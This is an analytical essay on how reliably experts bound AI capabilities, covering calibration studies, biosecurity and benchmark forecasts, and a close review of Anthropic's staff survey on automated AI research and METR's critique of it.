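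Differences between experts seem to last. Cooke and colleagues shuffled the answers among the members of each panel 1,000 times. The original panel's average calibration score beat 95% of the shuffled versions in 20 of the 49 studies, when two or three would be expected if the experts differed only by luck. A regulator can therefore learn something by testing experts on questions with known answers before relying on the limits they give, even if the experts' qualifications look much the same.

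Combining experts' judgments also helps a great deal. When Cooke and colleagues averaged the probability distributions from each panel, the results had an average calibration score of 0.54 on questions held back for testing. A perfectly calibrated source would average 0.5. Giving more weight to experts who had done better on other questions produced narrower ranges and a score of 0.43. This is good evidence that a group's combined judgment can set reliable limits even when most of its members can't do so individually.

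The combined limit depends on how the experts' ranges are averaged, though. If one expert's 90% range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11, averaging the endpoints gives 5 to 6, which neither expert considers likely. If a regulator then treats 6 as a 95% upper limit, the second expert is at least 95% sure that the limit is wrong. Averaging the experts' probabilities instead gives weight to both ranges and puts the upper limit above 10.

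Members of an AI panel may also share a blind spot, which averaging their answers does not remove. AI changes quickly, and its experts may have fewer comparable cases to draw on than the experts on Cooke's panels, which have covered subjects such as nuclear safety, food-borne disease and volcanoes.

### Virologists and a written test

Some forecasts about AI have already proved far too slow. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a 2025 study of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters. One question asked when AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments. The median answer was after 2030, according to the study's paper, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*.

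The institute then worked with SecureBio to measure how the virologists and the models performed. By April 2025, OpenAI's o3 model was doing as well as the top team. This happened within months of the survey and about five years earlier than forecast.

The error mattered for the experts' estimates of risk. The median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the top team. By the experts' own estimates, anyone who used the lower figure because the capability seemed years away would have underestimated the risk by a factor of five. The experts also thought that safeguards on models and checks on orders for synthetic DNA could bring the risk back close to 0.3%.

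The study shows that the experts' median forecasts were much too slow, but those medians do not show whether their 95% bounds held. An expert with a median date after 2030 might still have thought there was a 20% chance of success by 2026, in which case success by then would not have broken a 95% bound.

### A laboratory trial with the opposite result

In the institute's next study of this kind, most forecasters expected too much of AI. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the results of an eight-week trial with 153 novices. The novices received laboratory materials and minimal instructions for tasks involved in rebuilding a virus. One group could use only the internet, and the other could also use several language models from mid-2025, some without their biological safeguards. The main result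 was the share of each group that completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

The forecasters included 30 superforecasters, people with an excellent record of prediction, as well as 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists.

| | Success with internet only | Success with internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Median forecast, superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
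| Median forecast, virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Median forecast, everyone | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists knew the most about the work and made the largest errors, although the groups of forecasters were too small for firm comparisons. About five people succeeded in one study group and four in the other, a difference that chance could easily explain. Chance is a less likely explanation for the gap between the result and the forecasts, because even allowing for it, the success rate with language models was probably below 12%, while the median forecast was 27%.

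At least half of the forecasters gave a median of 27% or more for that group. Any upper limits they set must have been higher, so those limits held. They held because most forecasters had overestimated the danger, so this trial provides little evidence of their skill at judging tails.

The virology test measured written answers, while the trial measured whether novices could do the work by hand. A model can give excellent advice that a beginner fails to ask for, understand or carry out. The experts expected good written answers too late and the practical benefit too soon. A judgment that AI "cannot help with virology" could therefore have been wrong about answering questions but right about helping novices do the work.

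The trial also covered only the models of mid-2025. Of the 65 people who answered a second survey after learning the results, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. They still expected the success rate with language models to rise, with a median forecast of 11% by 2030.

### Benchmarks and the Mathematical Olympiad

A 2022 forecasting tournament tests upper limits more closely, because the participants gave probabilities that can be compared with the results. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports how 169 superforecasters and subject experts did on the first 38 questions with known answers. Four of these questions asked how well AI would do on benchmarks, counting the International Mathematical Olympiad as a benchmark. The table gives the probability each group assigned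 to what happened.

| Result | Superforecasters | Subject experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If each figure is read as the chance of at least as much progress as occurred, progress exceeded both groups' medians on all four questions, since every figure is below 50%. A 90% upper limit would have failed in four of the eight cases, when fewer than one failure should be expected. A 95% limit would have failed only once, for the superforecasters on the Olympiad.

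The limits therefore did better than the medians, but the 90% limits failed about five times as often as they should have. The evidence is thin. The figures describe groups, and all four questions depended on the same few years of AI progress, so a single surprise about its speed could have caused most of the errors.

The Olympiad also shows how much a limit depends on when someone sets it. In August 2024, Metaculus opened a similar question, *When will a publicly-available LLM achieve gold on the International Math Olympiad* (2024). Its 21 forecasters gave a median of December 2025, with a middle 50% range from late June 2025 to September 2026. AI systems reached gold level in July 2025, though the companies had not yet released those systems to the public. In July 2026, according to *Hurtling through 2026*, several AI systems scored full marks. Both dates fall inside the range. These forecasters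 had two more years of evidence than those in the tournament and were forecasting over a much shorter period.

*Hurtling through 2026* also scores its author's low-end and high-end predictions. AI fulfilled a low-end prediction for mathematics by solving the hardest problem at the 2026 Olympiad. A high-end prediction, that a model could make an excellent ten-hour text adventure game from a one-paragraph prompt, had not come true by the middle of the year. One upper limit that has held so far is weak evidence, but a longer record of such predictions could show how reliable a forecaster's limits are.

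The wording of a question can make a negative forecast correct even after AI has gained the ability. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, experts and superforecasters both gave a median probability of about 20% that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics by 2030. The superforecaster Dan Mayland gave 2% by 2027, mainly because the Clay Mathematics Institute waits at least two years after publication before it recognises a solution.

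OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of these problems, on the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026. Mayland's forecast for 2027 will still count as correct, because the two years will not have passed. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), which gave a 26.5% chance before 2030, requires the AI to work independently and a journal to publish the proof. These forecasts depend partly on what institutions do, so anyone using them as limits on what AI can do should check what a "yes" requires.

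### Errors in both directions

Forecasts of AI test scores have more often been too low than too high. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes earlier examples. In one, machine learning experts surveyed in mid-2022 thought AI would take years to write a high school history essay, but ChatGPT appeared months later. OpenAI had finished training the underlying model early in 2022, so part of the experts' mistake was about what AI could already do.

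Errors were smaller in a later survey. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the median predictions of 421 people with the best results by the end of 2025.

| Benchmark | Score when people forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
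| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

Two forecasts were almost exactly right and one was too high. The largest error was on cybersecurity, where a low forecast could lead a developer to omit safeguards. The median forecaster also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse to "high", which it did. But that rating is a company's judgment, and the laboratory trial shows that such a judgment could be far from what novices can do.

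Participants in this survey were unusually interested in AI, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared a wider set of forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it less. The main exception was the leaders of AI companies, who were slightly too optimistic.

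Some other forecasters who expected very fast progress were also too optimistic at first. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measured progress had run at about 65% of the speed in their published scenario, a figure they later revised to about 75%. But by November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) had calculated from METR's estimates, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, that the speed-up in AI research due to AI was five months ahead of that scenario. They called this "very unexpected".

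Forecasts of practical effects show no such consistent bias. The 421 forecasters expected three leading AI companies to reach a combined $16 billion in annualised revenue, and the total was $30.4 billion. But they also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did. In the 2022 tournament, forecasters overestimated progress in climate technology. A rule that always raises experts' estimates would also have made the laboratory forecasts worse.

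A forecaster can also be right often by always expecting little to happen. Individual participants in the 2022 tournament did not beat a simple rule that assumed no change, partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events that did not happen. A good record of this kind gives little reason to believe a forecaster's next claim that something will not happen.

The evidence therefore does not show that experts are better calibrated about limits than about values. On the four benchmark questions from 2022, their upper limits held more often than their medians, as higher figures should, but the 90% limits failed far more often than their stated confidence implied. The published results for AI capabilities are mostly medians, which cannot be used to measure how often experts' 95% upper limits hold. Measuring that would require a large set of such limits, recorded before the tests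 and scored separately from lower limits.

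## Anthropic's use of staff judgments to rule out automated AI research

Developers rarely publish enough for outsiders to check how experts concluded that a model cannot do something. Anthropic's judgment that Claude Opus 4.6 could not replace an entry-level researcher is one of the best-documented exceptions. Anthropic reported its staff's judgment in February 2026, and METR then examined the questions behind it. By November, Anthropic had announced that it met a threshold for automated AI research.

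### The survey of 16 staff

Anthropic's policy at the time called for extra safeguards once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. The company tested for this ability and set scores below which a model clearly lacked it. According to Anthropic's system card, Opus 4.6 had roughly reached those scores. On one task it made machine learning code run 427 times faster, and the company considered a 300-fold speedup equivalent to 40 hours of an expert's work. On research tasks that included scaled-down versions of the company's own projects, it scored 0.613, just above the 0.6 that the tests' designer had equated with an entry-level researcher.

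The tests could no longer show that Opus 4.6 fell short of the threshold, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff. Anthropic asked them whether the model could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its scaffold and tools. Earlier surveys had focused on the models' heaviest users, but this one deliberately included people in infrastructure and maintenance roles. Anthropic reported that none of them believed the model met the threshold.

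The staff also gave reasons. They thought the model had enough "raw power" for research but could not manage a week-long task with the usual ambiguities, and did not understand the company's priorities well enough to make trade-offs. It missed simple solutions, lost track of large codebases and struggled to change its plans when it learned something new. These observations are better evidence than the count of votes, because the staff saw failures that would happen less often if the model could do the job.

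But some of the same staff thought Opus 4.6 could already do the job with a sufficiently powerful scaffold. The 427-fold result gives this view some support, because the model achieved it with an experimental scaffold that more than doubled its result with the standard one. The staff's "no" therefore depended on the word "modest" and on a forecast of how much scaffolds would improve in three months.

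Their estimates of how much the model had already raised their productivity also varied widely, from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%. Some of this spread is probably real, since people in different jobs gain different amounts. Still, if colleagues disagree this much about their own work, outsiders have little reason to expect them to be precise about tools that nobody has built yet.

In the system card, Anthropic called its case for ruling out automated AI research "more tenuous than for any previous model" and described the margin to the threshold as unclear. It also considered it highly probable that models in the near future could cross the threshold.

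### What METR found in the questionnaire

METR began its official review on March 6, using unpublished material that included the survey questions, and sent Anthropic the result on April 27. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but did not, and it redacted nothing.

The most serious problem was the choice of answers, the lowest of which was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Someone who put the chance at 1% and someone who put it at 45% would have given the same answer. Even if all 16 had chosen it from the start, their average estimate could have been anywhere from zero to just under 50%. METR thought such answers could not show that the capability was very unlikely, and recommended adding an option such as "<1%" or letting people write in any percentage.

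Only 11 of the 16 chose that answer at first. Anthropic contacted the other five and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. If those five originally meant a chance of at least 50%, the group's average estimate was at least about 16%, even if the other 11 put the chance at zero.

One of the five never directly answered the question. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", but still counted the response as a "no". In its original review, METR treated this miscount as a significant problem. It suggested it would be more accurate to say that 15 people put the chance below 50% after the follow-ups and one did not answer directly. METR expected Anthropic to correct the report.

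Anthropic also followed up only with the five people whose answers implied a higher risk. If several of them had misunderstood the threshold, some of the other 11 may have too, perhaps by imagining a harder one. Following up with those 11 as well would have largely removed this problem. METR rated the issue as minor and saw no sign that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone, though it had only summaries of the conversations.

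METR was similarly concerned that the survey's wording could nudge staff towards understating the model's abilities. The title included ASL-4, the next level of safeguards, and Anthropic told staff in the first line that their answers would help in "ruling out or in" that level. The table containing the main question covered abilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the AI commentator Mowshowitz quotes a sharper criticism from the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who did not expect the model to be dangerous but saw clear potential for groupthink and for professional and social pressure.

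### Whether staff can judge the limits of elicitation

Some of METR's doubts would have remained even with better wording. METR was sceptical that people are well calibrated about AI's effect on their work, and especially that they can judge the upper limits of elicitation for a model they have not used much. Some of the staff had tried only earlier versions of Opus 4.6.

METR's scepticism came from its own randomised trials. In the best known, from 2025, 16 experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks in software projects they knew well, and METR randomly allowed or barred AI on each task. The programmers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, but it increased it by 19%. Afterwards, they still believed that AI had cut it by 20%.

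The trial is strong evidence that people can misjudge AI's effect on work they do every day. But the programmers overestimated AI, so if Anthropic's staff made the same mistake, they would have been too ready to say that Opus 4.6 could do the job. The trial does not show that people set upper limits too low. Better evidence for that is the record of models such as Opus 4.5, whose score on CORE-Bench nearly doubled with a different scaffold. Anthropic's staff could have made both errors at once, overestimating how much the model helped them with current tools and underestimating what it would do with better ones. In that case, shifting every answer in the same direction would not have corrected for both.

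### Why METR still agreed

METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's rating of "very low" risk if it had seen only the evidence in the company's report. It agreed because of other evidence, mainly its own tests of Opus 4.6 and several months of public use without a credible report that the model had automated research in any important field. Anthropic also privately shared examples of the model's mistakes and an analysis of how staff used it, which METR found helpful but not sufficient.

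METR's time horizon for Opus 4.6 could not have ruled out automated AI research on its own, because its 95% interval reached 66 hours, well over a working week. The record of public use was probably stronger evidence, because many companies would profit from a model that could replace researchers, and people who sell AI tools would have advertised one.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how little the survey may have added. Suppose a reviewer starts with a 10% chance that the model can do the job. If it cannot, there is a 95% chance that nobody says "yes" by the end of the survey. If it can, the chance is 60%, because of the broad answer box, the follow-ups and the difficulty of judging a model near the threshold. The likelihood ratio is about 1.6, so the survey lowers the reviewer's 10% to 6.6%. Now suppose that, if the model could do the job, there would be only a 5% chance of months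 passing without a credible report. The absence of reports alone would lower the 10% to about 0.55%, and adding the survey would lower it to 0.35%.

Anthropic's conclusion was probably true, but this is weak evidence that experts can state limits reliably, because the survey might well have come out the same way if the model had been somewhat more capable. Many of the faults lay in how Anthropic collected the staff judgments, so the case does not prove that such judgments are worthless. The same 16 people could have provided much better evidence if Anthropic had offered finer answer choices and followed up with everyone in the same way.

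METR could also partly see how the forecast had turned out, because the survey asked about the next three months and most of that period had passed by the time METR finished. Anthropic had to decide in February whether to release the model, and a developer making that decision cannot yet draw on months of public experience with the model.

### How the threshold changed

Anthropic changed its threshold for automated research during the year, so its later statements are about a different question from the one it asked its staff.

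| Anthropic's document | Threshold | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| System card, February 2026 | Fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher | Not crossed, but the margin is unclear |
| Risk report, February 2026 | Fully automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of large, top-tier research teams in critical fields | Not met, and the risk is very low |
| Risk report, August 2026 | An updated threshold for AI research, with a doubling of speed as the comparison | Speed not yet doubled, and the risk is low |
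| Stock-market filing, November 2026 | AI-driven acceleration of progress, whether observed or expected | Met, because of expected progress |

The system card treated dramatic acceleration as a separate and higher threshold. The February risk report put it alongside full automation, although the report's evidence was still mostly about whether the model could replace one junior employee. Anthropic's August report has a section on a further update to the AI research threshold.

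Speed deserved more attention because, as METR had objected in the spring, research could accelerate dangerously without full automation. A company can double its pace of research even if no model could take over any single person's job.

The change also means that the November announcement does not prove the February judgment wrong. Opus 4.6 may have been unable to replace an entry-level researcher, as the staff thought, even if later models greatly accelerated research. But the change makes it harder to measure how often Anthropic's staff are right about this kind of limit, because the company moved to a new question before anyone had fully settled the old one.

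### The August report and the factor of two

Anthropic's August report covers February to July 2026 and includes more capable models, among them Mythos 5 and an unreleased system called Model 2. The company raised its risk rating for automated research from "very low" to "low". A commentary on the report's security implications, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), describes the rating as unchanged but held with noticeably less conviction.

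By this time Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code Anthropic added to its main software, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). The company publicly reported that AI had sped up its research a good deal, though "not yet by a factor of 2".

METR also saw a private version of the report, in which Anthropic was less certain. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic's central estimate of the acceleration was just below a factor of two. The company thought this figure was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to readers than "less than two".

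METR's complaint is fair, because "not yet by a factor of 2" is an upper bound, and Anthropic set it almost exactly at its best estimate. Even allowing for Anthropic's view that the estimate was probably too high, such a bound has only a slightly better than even chance of being true. A bound that deserved 95% confidence would have been well above 2. The staff survey had a similar flaw, because "below 50%" could mean 45%, so it is no basis for calling the chance very low.

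Mowshowitz pointed out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust that oversees Anthropic had not used its power to request an outside review of the company's report. METR reviewed the section on automated research anyway, as part of a larger investigation inside the company.

### METR's findings and Anthropic's announcement in November

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) was based on an 11-week investigation that included interviews with about 15 employees. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. These findings are compatible because an early warning is useful only if it comes while the danger is still small.

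METR's main estimate was that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that this estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes other companies' models. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80% of it to help from AI.

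*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Greenblatt's figures are within METR's widest range, so they may still prove right. But if METR's central estimate is correct, these outside experts expected much too little acceleration.

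This also limits the argument METR made in the spring from the lack of public reports. If Opus 4.6 could have replaced researchers at thousands of companies, someone would probably have noticed and reported it. But a single company whose research has become twice as fast may have commercial reasons to keep the details private, so a lack of public reports is much weaker evidence against a speedup like that.

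On November 10, five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic declared in its stock-market filing that its threshold had been met because of expected progress. The policy allows this because the threshold applies if the company either observes or expects the acceleration. Ajeya Cotra of METR read the evidence differently and thought dramatic acceleration had already arrived.

Anthropic's reasoning deserves some credit. A company that waits for proof of a dangerous capability may act too late, and this announcement erred on the side of caution. Anthropic had also warned in February that its assessments would become "substantially more ambiguous", and they did within six months. Its forecast that models in the near future could cross the threshold also looks good, although "could" and "near future" are vague and the threshold has since changed.

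This sequence is some evidence against the view that limits are easier to know than predictions. In February, Anthropic's staff struggled to support a claim about what their current model could not do, yet the company was confident about how its models would progress. By November it was acting on its forecast while still declining to say that its current models had crossed the threshold. One company's experience cannot show which kind of judgment is usually better, but experts who watch a steady trend may sometimes know more about next year's models than about the exact limits of current ones.

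### Publishing the evidence

METR's reviewers could find the faults in the survey because they had the questionnaire. Someone who read only Anthropic's February risk report would have learned that none of the 16 participants believed the model met the threshold, but the system card disclosed that five of them had first answered differently.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argued in September that outsiders should not have to rely on judgments like these. Cotra was writing about the risk of humans losing control of AI, which is hard to bound with confidence "even over a horizon of months" because nobody knows how quickly AI might begin to improve itself. Cotra thinks companies' claims about this risk are too general for any auditor to cleanly confirm or refute. Cotra therefore thinks detailed evidence is needed more urgently than verification, and that companies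 and outside investigators should publish as much of it as they can.

Cotra gives three reasons. Companies could copy each other's safety methods, which they now learn about mostly from public documents. Independent scientists, who have less to gain from rapid progress than company employees do, could join the discussion. The public could also judge the evaluators, because readers who see only a verdict can't tell whether the reviewer was careful or just friendly to the company. Readers would still have to trust evaluators to report their findings truthfully, but they would not have to accept the evaluators' interpretation.

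The AI safety organisation Redwood Research makes a related proposal in *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*. It recommends that companies publish reports compiling the evidence about their current and near-future risks, because publishing only a safety case would leave people with a worse understanding of the danger. Anthropic's risk reports partly fit this description. They contain far more than a verdict, but the February report reduced the staff's answers to a single sentence where the details mattered most.

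Publishing evidence can have serious drawbacks, as METR's November assessment shows. Anthropic let METR state its main conclusions freely but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR quotes the company's explanation that it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". If the evidence would help competitors build powerful models sooner, publishing it could increase the risk it was meant to clarify. METR listed the kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing but cannot check the conclusions that depend on it.

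This reason for secrecy is much stronger for details of how Anthropic trains its models than for the February survey. Competitors would have learned very little from the questionnaire and 16 anonymous answers, and readers could have seen that the lowest answer option covered every probability below 50%.
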